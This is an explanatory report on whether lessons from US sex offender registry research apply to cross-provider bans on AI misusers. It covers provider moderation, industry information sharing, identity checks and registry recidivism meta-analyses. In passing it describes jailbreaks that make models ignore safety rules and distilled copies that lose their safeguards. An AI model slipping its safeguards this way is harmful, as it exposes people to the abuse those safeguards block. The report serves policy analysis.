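# Lessons from offender registry research for cross-provider bans on people who misuse AI

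## What offender registries and AI account bans do

An offender registry is an official list of people convicted of certain crimes, who must keep their details on it up to date. American states keep registries mainly for sex offenders, and researchers have studied their effects for decades. AI account bans are newer and more limited. A company that offers access to AI models (a provider) closes a customer's account after deciding that the customer has broken its rules. The ban covers only that provider's services. Some people want other providers to apply it too, which would make it a cross-provider ban.

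Registries are the closest thing to a long-term test of cross-provider AI bans, since they also try to control people through a list of past wrongdoing. The two systems differ more than this similarity suggests, so how much of the registries' record applies to the bans depends on what each system does.

### How the American registries grew

Registration began as a way for local police to keep track of criminals in general. The legal scholar Wayne Logan, in *Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, traces it to the 1930s, when American towns and cities began requiring people convicted of felonies (serious crimes) to report to the authorities. In 1947, California set up the first statewide registry solely for sex offenders. A handful of other states passed registration laws in the following decades, but legislators otherwise paid little attention to registration.

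That changed with a few widely reported crimes against children. In 1989 a man abducted 11-year-old Jacob Wetterling in Minnesota. In 1990 Washington state opened registry information to residents after a recently released offender sexually abused a boy there. In 1994 a neighbor with two earlier convictions for sexual assault raped and murdered 7-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey, and her mother said Megan would be alive if the family had known about him.

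Congress then passed a series of laws. *Legislative History of Federal Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, from the Justice Department's registry office (the SMART Office), lists the Jacob Wetterling Act of 1994 as the first. The act set baseline standards for state registries, with terms of ten years for most offenders and life for those it called "sexually violent predators". States that did not comply stood to lose a tenth of their federal crime-fighting money. The act let officials tell the public about a registrant when safety required it, but did not oblige them to.

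At first, most states made little use of the option to inform the public. By 1996 every state had a registry, but in most states only local police could see it, according to the Library of Congress' *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2022), a review of the research for the Justice Department. The federal Megan's Law of 1996 required states to inform the public, which had been optional. In the same year, Congress created a national FBI database that only law enforcement could use, so confidential and public registries developed at the same time. A 2003 law then required every state to run a registry website.

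The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 replaced the earlier federal standards with stricter ones. It sorts offenders into tiers by the crime they were convicted of. According to the SMART Office's *Registration FAQs*, people in the lowest tier must appear in person once a year for 15 years, those in the middle tier every six months for 25 years, and those in the highest every three months for life. States may require more than this, but a state that requires less loses a tenth of a federal justice grant. Logan counted only nineteen states that had substantially met the standards by January 2017. Some of the others objected to the cost or to registering juveniles.

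Registries have kept growing because people are added steadily and stay on them for a long time. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that helps police find missing children, counted more than 972,000 registrants in a 2024 survey, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. Logan cites an estimate that about 12% of registrants are in prison or in civil commitment (confinement by court order outside the criminal system).

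Some states have also copied the model for other crimes. The SMART Office's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification in the United States* (2024) mentions registries for arson in Ohio, methamphetamine offenses in Oklahoma and white-collar crime in Utah. But nearly all the research is about sex offenders.

### Registration, notification and restrictions

People who talk about "the registry" tend to run together registration, notification and restrictions, which are separate controls that work in different ways.

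Registration requires offenders to give their details to the police, who keep them confidential. Besides a name and address, federal standards call for fingerprints, palm prints, a DNA sample, a current photograph, vehicle and employer information, phone numbers and internet identifiers such as email addresses. A registrant who knowingly fails to update these details and travels between states faces up to ten years in federal prison. Registration is meant to help police find a suspect faster after a new crime, and to deter registrants from reoffending because they know this.

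Notification makes registry entries public in the hope that neighbors will take precautions. Officials once used flyers and community meetings and now mostly use websites. Federal rules forbid these sites to show the victim's identity, the registrant's Social Security number, passport numbers or internet identifiers, or any arrest that did not end in conviction. Most states' websites list everyone on the registry, based on the conviction alone. Logan notes that Minnesota lists only those it assesses as highly likely to offend again.

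Restrictions most often forbid registrants to live, work or spend time near schools and playgrounds. States and towns add these restrictions, which are not part of the federal registry standards, and sometimes apply them to people whose crime did not involve a child. Private companies also add their own. NCMEC points out that online platforms can check the public registries to enforce terms of service that ban registrants.

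A study that finds confidential registration helped the police does not show that a public website helps anyone, let alone that a rule about living near schools does.

In these terms, an AI ban is a restriction because it takes a tool away from someone. A list of banned people shared only among providers would add something like police-only registration, and publishing the list would add notification. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a banned user has no duty to report a new address, or anything else, to anyone.

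### How an AI provider bans an account

The process usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what ChatGPT users write and do. They include classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Google runs similar scans on the Gemini API, which lets outside developers use its models. It keeps prompts and responses for 55 days for this purpose, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

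When these systems flag an exchange at OpenAI, trained reviewers read it along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behavior over time. They need this context because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying what the user meant, and a novelist may ask the same question as someone planning a bombing.

Three documents from OpenAI and Google mention human review, but none gives the share of bans that a person checked first. OpenAI's April 2026 account describes human assessment as the step after a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that the team "may review" flagged content. Google says manual review may happen when a project consistently shows suspicious activity.

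A provider's response depends on how serious the violation looks and whether it is a repeat. The mildest response is a warning. According to *Our Approach to User Safety* by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the company can also make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and it lifts the extra filtering after a period with few or no violations. For customers who build products on its programming interface, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business may get a warning for what its own users typed. Google lists an email, temporary usage limits and a temporary suspension before account closure, which is a last resort and can extend to the customer's other Google services.

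Providers do not always warn users before closing their accounts. When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offense, it aims to cut off access at once. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect and stop new ones. This last step is meant to prevent ban evasion, in which a banned user returns under a new account or someone else's. It requires a provider to consider the person as well as the account.

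Many bans have nothing to do with dangerous conduct. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve. Its *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, but because of these other reasons, that figure is not a count of people misusing AI. Anyone who wanted to share bans would first have to sort them by reason.

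A banned user can appeal, normally through a link in the notice or a form on the website, and the company that imposed the ban decides the appeal. OpenAI asks for the account details and the reasons the closure was a mistake, and warns that a review may not restore the account.

Most cases stay between the company and the user. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more depth, using structured criteria and advice from mental health and behavioral experts. It notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Reports of child abuse material go separately to NCMEC, which received 15,079 from Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

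### Some terms from criminology

*Deterrence* is preventing an act through fear of its consequences. For example, a student might decide against asking a chatbot to write a phishing email (a message that tricks people into revealing their passwords) because losing the account would hurt their coursework. Deterrence only works on people who know about the penalty and have something to lose by it.

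*Displacement* is the shift of harmful activity to another place, target or tool when one is blocked. If a shop installs cameras and its shoplifters move to the shop next door, the first shop records fewer thefts, but the total number on the street doesn't fall. Similarly, an AI provider that looks only at its own service could conclude that its bans reduced misuse when the banned users had just moved to another provider.

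*Recidivism* is offending again after a conviction. Researchers usually measure it by new arrests or convictions, because those leave a record. Logan cites Justice Department figures showing that 5.3% of sex offenders released from American prisons in 1994 were rearrested for another sex crime within three years. Such figures omit unreported crimes. AI providers may also miss repeat misuse, because a banned user who returns under a new name and misbehaves again looks like a first offender unless the provider connects the accounts.

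The *base rate* is the share of a population that does what one is trying to detect. If 100 of a provider's million users are planning a violent crime, the base rate is one in ten thousand.

A *false positive* is a person listed or banned who did not do what the rule forbids, such as a nurse who loses an account for asking which drug doses are fatal. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that a detector catches 99 of the 100 planners in the example above and wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else, or 9,999 innocent people. Only about one flag in a hundred is then correct. The detector is good by most standards, but planners are so rare that the quality of the human review after a flag matters a great deal.

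### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Both systems use past conduct to prevent future harm, and both depend on recognizing a person who turns up again. They differ most in their basis for listing someone. Nearly everyone on a sex offender registry is there because of a conviction, and so, as the SMART Office stresses, has already had criminal proceedings and the constitutional protections that come with them. A foreign conviction does not count if the court lacked basic safeguards of fairness. An AI ban rests on a company's own finding, which makes it closer to an arrest without a conviction, and federal rules keep such arrests off the public registry websites. But losing an account is a far lighter burden than decades of reporting to the police under threat of prison, so a provider can reasonably act on less proof than a court needs, although this argument gets weaker with each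 additional provider that applies the ban.

The other big difference between registries and AI account bans is reach. The American system also consists of separate registries, which people search through a national website about 10 million times a month, but these registries now exchange information. Before 2006 many did not, and offenders could avoid notice by moving to another state, according to the SMART Office's *Recognizing the 20th Anniversary of the Adam Walsh Act*. It describes tribal lands, which national efforts had left out, as "safe havens". If AI providers shared information, they could keep banned users from moving unnoticed from one provider to another. Sharing could not stop those users from turning to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without an account at the developer.

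| | Offender registry | AI account ban | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent repeat harm by people with a record | The same, along with enforcing ordinary terms of service | Yes, for bans over serious misuse |
| Basis | Almost always a criminal conviction | A company's own finding | No. No court has tested the facts, so errors are a greater worry |
| Who enforces it | The state, with police and prisons | A private firm, which can refuse service | In part. The ban is both lighter and easier to defy |
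| What it attaches to | A person at a physical address, with fingerprints and DNA on file | An online account, which a person can replace | Only if the provider can tell who is behind the account |
| Who can see it | Police see everything, the public a large part | Normally the company and the user | For police-only registration, yes. For public notification, no |
| Reach | Separate registries with shared minimum rules and data exchange | Many providers, plus downloadable models that need no account | Poorly. Leaving the system is much easier |

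## Proposals to share bans, verify identity and exclude people for good

As of early December 2026, no AI providers are known to keep a shared list of banned users, but parts of such a system exist. Six large companies tell one another about attacks on their models, some providers ask some customers for a passport, and a British court has barred a man from AI tools for five years.

Sharing bans, verifying identity and excluding people for good are separate measures, though people who talk about "blocking bad actors" often blur them. When a provider shares a ban, it tells another provider about someone it has caught. Identity verification (checking that a user is a specific person, usually with an official document and a live photograph) helps a provider recognize that person under a new account. Lasting exclusion is a decision about how long the person stays out. A provider could ban someone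 for life and tell no one, or warn every competitor and let the person back after a month.

### The weakest-link argument for sharing

One reason to share bans is that people banned by one company can turn to another. If ten companies offer advanced models and nine exclude people who want to use them to build harmful AI, those people will go to the tenth and build it anyway.

One proposal is for companies to share information voluntarily. They would exchange lists of blocked IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), lists of stolen credit cards, and summaries of investigations with private details removed. They would also share detection software and advice, including which vendors' tools are worth paying for. The rationale is that many of the companies that are weak links want to stop abusers but don't know how. At present, each company has to find out for itself what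 others have already learned.

That is plausible for a startup with no investigators, but it does nothing about a company that doesn't care, or about open-weight models. Congress could set minimum standards for states with looser registries, but it has no similar control over models people have already downloaded.

The information in the proposal also identifies people much less reliably than a registry entry does. One IP address may serve a whole university dormitory, and the name on a stolen credit card belongs to the victim. Such lists can help a company decide which sign-ups to check more closely, but using them to exclude people would do a lot of harm to innocent people.

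### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

AI companies share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing Agreement* announcement.

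The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Forum describes in *FMF Information Sharing*:

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.
- *Threats* are attempts to get into a model without authorization or to manipulate it.
- *Capabilities of concern* are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

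Nearly all of this is about methods and models. People appear only under threats, where the Forum's examples include "potential threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators". In computer security, an indicator is usually a technical trace of an attack, such as an IP address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Under the agreement, one member could therefore point out a particular attacker to another.

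But the Forum defines threats as threats to the models. A group trying to steal a model's files clearly fits that definition, and someone who spends weeks jailbreaking a chatbot arguably does too. A man who asks a chatbot to help him find his former wife's new address probably doesn't, though many supporters of a shared ban list would want him on it.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, model testing and better defenses. Two of them, building profiles of threat actors and improving the systems that detect misuse, could affect individual users. The Forum mentions no duty to ban anyone, but a member that learned of a suspected attacker could search its own service for the account and close it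 under its own rules. The arrangement is therefore signal sharing, in which a company passes on information for the recipient to investigate.

The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that companies stop sharing information when they fear that regulators, courts or competitors will use it against them. It also warns against overwhelming recipients with reports that lack context or clear relevance. A feed of every ban by every provider, including the many for ordinary breaches of terms, would overwhelm recipients in this way.

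By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and details of security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance on prompts that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. The Forum reports that the exchange helped members make their models safer. However, its update doesn't give the number of accounts or people identified, so an outsider cannot tell whether members have ever used the exchange to catch a particular user.

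The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, which it will need to do if the weakest-link argument is right. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, or any startup.

### The campaign against copying

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum's channel for a more commercial purpose, detecting *adversarial distillation*, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a strong model's answers to a great many questions. This has many legitimate uses, but the three companies object to competitors, mainly Chinese ones, who do it on an industrial scale in breach of the companies' terms of service.

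The companies could lose their lead, but copying also creates a safety problem, which Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, explained to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases it as an open-weight model, people whom the original provider had banned can use much the same abilities without an account.

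It is unclear how far the cooperation goes. Bloomberg's sources described companies sharing information to detect copying attempts, but Just Security, writing in August, found that American companies were not working together to stop them. It quotes Meserole as testifying that, because of antitrust law, members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts can be true if the companies share information about what copying looks like and then each act alone. Just Security's writers helped develop a bill to relax the antitrust rules, so they have a reason to stress the legal obstacle, though they acknowledge that rivalry may also hold the companies back.

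A more ambitious version would share data about accounts. Just Security quotes a list by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of what companies could usefully exchange: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can discover that they received the same text without showing it to each other. By pooling such data, providers might detect a copier who spreads questions over hundreds of accounts at several companies to look harmless to each one.

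Copying is about the most favorable case for a common blocklist, because it threatens the companies' own business and the culprits are organizations whose privacy few people worry about. If the companies have still only discussed how to detect it, a joint list of individual fraudsters or stalkers, whose victims are strangers to the companies, looks some way off.

### What companies' own terms allow

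In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI already reserves the right to give personal data to "industry peers" if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms or policies. The data can include information about how the person used its services. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks clauses in companies' terms, quotes the same wording about industry peers from OpenAI's policy for the rest of the world.

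OpenAI's policy therefore allows it to give another provider the name of a banned user, though privacy law might still prevent this. The clause covers everything from a bomb plot to a minor breach of the terms. It isn't evidence that OpenAI actually shares names. The policy also lets OpenAI receive information about abuse from "trusted security and safety partners", whom it doesn't name.

Neither of two industry plans from late 2026 is a step toward a shared list of users. In one, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a system for reporting mishaps with AI agents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participants would disclose certain security incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The system would cover the behavior of software and would not produce a list of users.

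The other plan comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly want to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they would model it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. FINRA can bar a broker from working for any of its member firms, but its bars apply only to people who work in the industry. A similar body for AI would discipline AI companies and perhaps their staff, and would have no obvious role in deciding which customers they serve.

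### Checking who a user is

A list of banned people is of little use to a company that doesn't know who its users are. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that users would "soon need" to show identification to use the service, which makes the change sound more general than it was. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or as part of other safety measures. Most of these triggers are vague, perhaps because a precise list would help people avoid them.

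When Anthropic asks a user to verify their identity, the user must photograph a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card. Anthropic rejects scans, digital licenses, student cards and temporary paper documents. The user may also have to take a live selfie to show that they are the person pictured in the document. Someone acting for an organization must add its legal name, address and registration number. Users who fail can try again several times, then ask Anthropic to look into the problem.

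An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that Anthropic added age and identity checks to the privacy policy for its consumer plans in July 2026. The data includes facial geometry, the measurements that software uses to compare faces, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The same article describes a security incident that left roughly 2,500 files connected with Persona accessible, though it remains unclear how sensitive they were. Leaked facial data poses a greater risk than a leaked password because people can't change their faces.

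OpenAI also uses outside firms to check ages and identities. Its privacy policy does not name them or explain what prompts a check.

Checks like these could make ban evasion much harder, because a passport in another name is far more difficult to get than a new email address. But they work only if the provider checks every new account and compares the results with its records of banned users. Anthropic checks only some accounts, so a banned person may be able to open another without being asked to verify their identity. Its explanation of the process lists enforcing its usage policies as one purpose of verification but doesn't mention any comparison with banned users.

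Anthropic is also not offering to build a register for the industry. It promises not to share identity data except with its fraud prevention partners or where the law requires it. Those partners may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. If several AI companies used the same partner, that partner would be technically well placed to notice a banned person signing up elsewhere, but telling the second company about the ban would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise.

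Banks are the usual comparison, because the law has long required them to establish who their customers are. They also screen customers against official sanctions lists and must monitor transactions for suspicious activity. AI providers have begun to check passports too, and they already monitor what their users do. But they have no official list of people who misuse AI, and any list they made themselves would rest on their own findings.

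Verification can also expose people to bans that have nothing to do with misuse. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had suspended their accounts just after they passed through the check. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic has no published rule against Russian citizens, and nobody has established that nationality caused the suspensions. But it does close accounts opened from countries it doesn't serve, and a company might easily mistake a citizen of such a country for a resident. If it shared the resulting ban along with the passport details, the subscriber in New Zealand could lose access to other providers.

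### Exclusion that lasts

OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company keep a banned account's data to protect its services from further abuse, even after the user asks it to delete the account. The policy sets no fixed time limit, so a banned user, unlike someone on an American registry, cannot look up how long the record will last.

Some companies, including Google, already extend a ban to other services under the same owner. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets the dating app Tinder ban people from "our affiliates' services" too. Tinder's parent company owns several other dating apps, so such a ban can cover a large part of the market. These bans are simpler than bans shared between competitors because the parent company holds the data and is responsible for mistakes.

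The grounds for a ban matter as much as its reach. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new usage policy targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. A company may reasonably refuse such customers, but if every ban spread automatically, someone who persistently insulted one company's chatbot would lose access to every other company's too. American registries have spread beyond sex offenses, which gives some reason to worry about this.

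Courts can exclude people on a firmer basis. In February 2024 a British court banned a 48-year-old man who had made more than 1,000 indecent images of children from using AI generation tools for five years without police permission. The order, apparently the first of its kind, covered text-to-image generators and "nudifying" websites, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. It specifically forbade Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can download and run on their own computers.

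That last item shows how a court order differs from a provider's ban. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, has no account to close when someone runs a downloaded copy. A court can still forbid the use, because its order binds the person wherever the software comes from, and breaking it is a crime. The police will have difficulty detecting a breach if he never goes online. The order also followed a conviction and had an end date, so it resembles a registry restriction much more closely than anything an AI company does.

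### Two lists that other industries already use

Companies in other industries have been sharing information about dangerous people for years. In March 2021, Uber and Lyft, the two big American ride-hailing companies, announced a program to share information about drivers and delivery workers. It covers those whom either has removed for the most serious kinds of sexual assault or for a physical assault that killed someone. HireRight, a background-check company, collects the entries, looks for matches and passes the information on.

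A driver can be listed without a conviction. The company that removes the driver decides whether the report is credible, just as an AI provider decides whether a user broke its rules. But Uber and Lyft have the advantage of already knowing their drivers' legal names and running background checks on them, so a match is fairly reliable. Another advantage is that the program covers only a few extremely serious acts, so a driver whom Uber drops for poor ratings or canceled trips doesn't go on the list.

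In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against the sexual exploitation of children online, launched Lantern, a looser program for sharing information about offenders. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and store images on a third service, so each company sees only part of the activity. Through Lantern, a company that finds such an offender can give the others *signals*, such as an email address, a username, the fingerprint of an image or a phrase that offenders use.

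A company that receives a signal has to investigate it under its own rules before acting. In a trial before Lantern's launch, the file-storage company Mega gave Meta web addresses linked to abuse material. Meta followed them up and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. By the end of 2024, companies had put more than a million signals into Lantern. This is not a count of offenders, because one person can generate many signals and some signals identify only a file.

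The schemes differ most in how closely they identify a person:

| | Methods of attack or abuse | Account identifiers | Names of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Yes | Allowed as threat indicators, but no figures published | Conceivable for "threat actors", with no reported case |
| Cooperation against copying | Yes, to help detect it | Proposed, but not confirmed | No reported case |
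| Lantern | Yes, such as coded phrases | Yes | Only if a username or email address reveals one |
| Uber and Lyft's program | No | Yes, to match drivers | Yes |

Lantern would be easier for AI providers to copy, since they could start with the email addresses and payment details they already hold. It also gives a wrongly accused user a second chance, because another company has to look at the evidence before closing the account. That protection depends on the second company having evidence of its own. In Mega's case, Meta could open the links and look. An AI provider that receives the email address of a suspected bomb-maker may find only a new account with three questions about chemistry homework, and would have to either take the first company's word or ignore the warning.

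## Whether registries reduce reoffending

Most researchers who have looked for an effect of American registries on reoffending have not found one. The study that people usually cite, Zgoba and Mitchell's meta-analysis *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (2021), pooled the results of 18 earlier studies and concluded that the laws "demonstrate no effect on recidivism". Critics of registries now treat the question as settled, as the title of the Sex Offense Litigation and Policy Resource Center's *Ineffective Costly and Harmful* (2025) suggests.

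The average effect of registries on reoffending is probably small, but results vary so much between studies that the average may not describe any actual registry. Some of the studies don't test registration at all.

### The pooled result

Zgoba and Mitchell searched for research from 1996, the year of the federal Megan's Law, to 2020. They found 1,280 publications, of which only 18 met their criteria and had usable figures. These 18 contained 42 results (effect sizes), because a study might report both arrests for any crime and convictions for sex crimes. Results about the same people are not independent, so the main calculation uses one per study.

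Each result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of reoffending for registered people divided by the odds for unregistered people. The odds are the chance that someone reoffends divided by the chance that they don't, so if 10 of every 100 unregistered offenders commit another crime, their odds are 10 to 90. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that registered people reoffended less.

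The pooled odds ratio was 0.962, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.685 to 1.351. If 10 in 100 people would reoffend without a registry, the central estimate is that 9.7 would with one, and the interval runs from about 7 to 13. The data are therefore consistent with a registry changing the number of people who reoffend by anything from a 30% reduction to a 30% increase.

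The studies' results also conflict. Six found significantly less reoffending among registered people and five found significantly more, meaning the differences were too large for chance to easily explain. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance, is 98.9%. One likely reason for these differences is that the studies test different laws. Hanson (2025), in *Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, notes that states vary in whom they list, how they classify people and how often they update the entries.

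The 0.962 comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that each study measures its own true effect and estimates the mean of those effects. When studies disagree this much, the model counts a study of 180 people nearly as heavily as one of 90,000. The other common choice, a fixed-effect model, assumes that all the studies measure the same effect, so the most precise ones dominate the average. It gives 0.865, a statistically significant reduction, which Zgoba and Mitchell report in a footnote. They are right to prefer the random-effects model, since these studies clearly don't all measure the same effect. But the conclusion of "no effect" depends on the choice of model, so it deserves a closer look.

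### What went into the average

Zgoba and Mitchell describe their sample as 474,640 formerly incarcerated people, but most of that total is a count of offenses. The largest study, by Prescott and Rockoff, contributes 328,260 sex offenses reported in 15 states.

Another 93,524 people come from *How Dangerous Are They?* (Cohen and Spidell, 2016), which followed 3,909 sex offenders and 89,615 other offenders, all men under federal supervision after prison. Within three years, police had arrested 17.5% of the sex offenders and 31.4% of the others. These percentages give the odds ratio of 0.463 used in the meta-analysis. But they only show that sex offenders were arrested less often than other offenders, and don't measure the effect of registration. Without these two studies, the sample shrinks to about 53,000.

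The same study is also a problem in Zgoba and Mitchell's separate calculation for sex crimes, which counts it as another reduction, with an odds ratio of 0.550. Cohen and Spidell's own figures show the opposite: police arrested 2.8% of the sex offenders for a new sex crime and 0.5% of the other men, an odds ratio of about 5.7. The 0.550 may be 5.50 with the decimal point misplaced.

The strangest entry is an odds ratio of 25.5, which Zgoba and Mitchell kept even though they noticed it was far larger than the rest. If 10 in 100 unregistered people reoffended, an odds ratio that high would mean 74 in 100 registered people did. The figure comes from Fundack's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Maryland Sex Offender Registry and Sex Offender Recidivism*, which used data on 1,985 registrants in two counties and 24 years of state crime figures. An odds ratio needs a comparison group, but the dissertation's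 abstract doesn't mention any unregistered offenders. Fundack concluded that registration has no deterrent effect, which is a much weaker claim than a 25-fold increase in the odds of reoffending.

The table below shows how much these choices matter. Its figures are this report's own calculations from the odds ratios in Zgoba and Mitchell's main table. Each study has equal weight, and the logarithms are averaged so that a halving and a doubling of the odds cancel out. With all 18 studies, this method reproduces the published average.

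| Studies included | Average odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.96 | 0.59 to 1.56 |
| Without Fundack | 0.79 | 0.60 to 1.05 |
| Also without Bouffard and Askew | 0.87 | 0.70 to 1.08 |
| Also without Cohen and Spidell | 0.91 | 0.74 to 1.12 |

Removing Fundack alone makes the reduction significant under a standard random-effects model, with an odds ratio of 0.78 (interval 0.63 to 0.97), but it isn't fair to drop an extreme result on one side only. The most favorable study, by Bouffard and Askew, has an odds ratio of 0.182, and it analyzed trends in sexual offense rates rather than following released offenders. Cohen and Spidell's study should be excluded in any case because it doesn't test registration. Without these three, the remaining 15 studies suggest that about 9 in 100 people reoffend instead of 10, but they are also compatible with no effect.

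The fixed-effect result is also fragile. Cohen and Spidell's study carries about 15% of the weight in that model. Without it, the estimate rises from 0.865 to about 0.97, and the interval just reaches 1.

A second meta-analysis, *Sex offender registration and community notification*, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), a state government research body, covers research up to November 2016. It is a useful check because it includes none of the three studies removed above. WSIPP's first review of the subject, *Does Sex Offender Registration and Notification Reduce Crime?* (2009), found only nine rigorous evaluations nationwide. In the later review, the two main pooled effects are close to zero, one slightly above and one slightly below, and neither is statistically significant. WSIPP estimates a 30% chance that the laws' benefits exceed their costs, though it counts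 only their effect on people already convicted. Most of the later review's studies also appear in Zgoba and Mitchell's analysis, so the agreement between the two adds less evidence than it seems to.

### What the individual studies compared

States don't choose at random who must register, so researchers have to compare registered offenders with offenders who went unregistered for some other reason. The quality of a study depends largely on how similar the two groups were.

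Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, used records of sex offenders released from prison in 15 states in 1994, only some of whom had to register. Zgoba and Mitchell's table lists 9,623 people for this study and gives an odds ratio of 1.009 for new sex crimes, which is almost no difference. For arrests of any kind, the odds ratio is 1.141, a small but significant increase. Agan also examined whether rape and sexual abuse declined in states after they introduced registries, and whether the addresses of registered offenders in Washington, D.C., helped predict where sex crimes would happen. Neither test supported registries. Most states kept their registries confidential in the mid-1990s, so the prisoner results apply better to early police lists than to modern public websites.

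South Carolina is a better test of the modern system. It registers offenders for life, whatever their risk, and has put all adult registrants online since 1999. *Effects of South Carolina's Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policy* (Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues, 2009) followed 6,064 men convicted of sex crimes committed between 1990 and 2004. Over an average of 8.4 years, 490 of them were charged with new sex crimes and 299 were convicted again. Registered men were no more or less likely to reoffend in any of the statistical models, which accounted for each man's time free.

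Zgoba and Mitchell nevertheless list this study as finding a statistically significant 15% increase in the odds. They used simple comparisons and left out results that adjusted for other factors, because studies adjust in different ways. Even so, their interval of 1.048 to 1.258 is suspiciously narrow. With only 490 men charged again, a simple comparison of two groups would have a wider interval that includes 1.

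The South Carolina team did find a possible effect on people who were not yet on the registry. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* (Letourneau, Levenson and colleagues, 2010), a report for the Justice Department, estimated that first-time arrests for sex crimes fell by about 11%, or roughly three cases a month, after registration began in 1995. The team saw no further decline after the website opened. Studies of first-time offending elsewhere have had mixed results. Vásquez and colleagues studied rape rates in ten states and found that, after the laws took effect, the rate fell significantly in three states, rose in one and showed no clear change in six.

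The report also describes a side effect that makes reoffending harder to measure. The chance that a defendant's sex charge would be reduced to a nonsexual one rose from 9% before registration to 15% after it began, and to 19% after the website opened. Prosecutors and judges may have reduced charges to avoid a penalty they couldn't adjust. A repeat sex offender whose charge is reduced this way can end up with a record that doesn't show a second sex crime.

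Minnesota, which reserves its widest warnings for high-risk offenders, provides the best-known evidence in favor of notification. Duwe and Donnay compared three groups of released offenders:

- 155 high-risk offenders about whom officials had warned the community widely. About 2% were convicted of another sex crime.
- 155 lower-risk offenders who were subject to limited notification. About 10% were convicted again.
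- 125 offenders released before the law, who would probably have been subject to the widest warnings. About 33% were convicted again.

A fall from 33% to 2% is large enough to raise doubts. Letourneau and colleagues point out that 33% is far above the usual rate over such a short period. Duwe and Donnay had to reconstruct which earlier offenders would have been high-risk, and they may have ended up with an unusually dangerous group. The high-risk offenders released under the law also received intensive supervision, which the researchers themselves thought might explain part of the result. This comparison can't separate the effect of warning neighbors from the effect of frequent visits by a parole officer.

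Results were less favorable in Zevitz's Wisconsin study of 213 offenders, all of whom a review committee had judged high-risk. Local officials chose only 47 of them for the widest notification. Within four and a half years, 19% of those 47 were arrested for a new sex crime, compared with 12% of the rest. The groups are small, and officials may have picked the men who worried them most, so the difference doesn't show that notification backfired. Still, it makes the Minnesota result harder to generalize.

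### The case for registries

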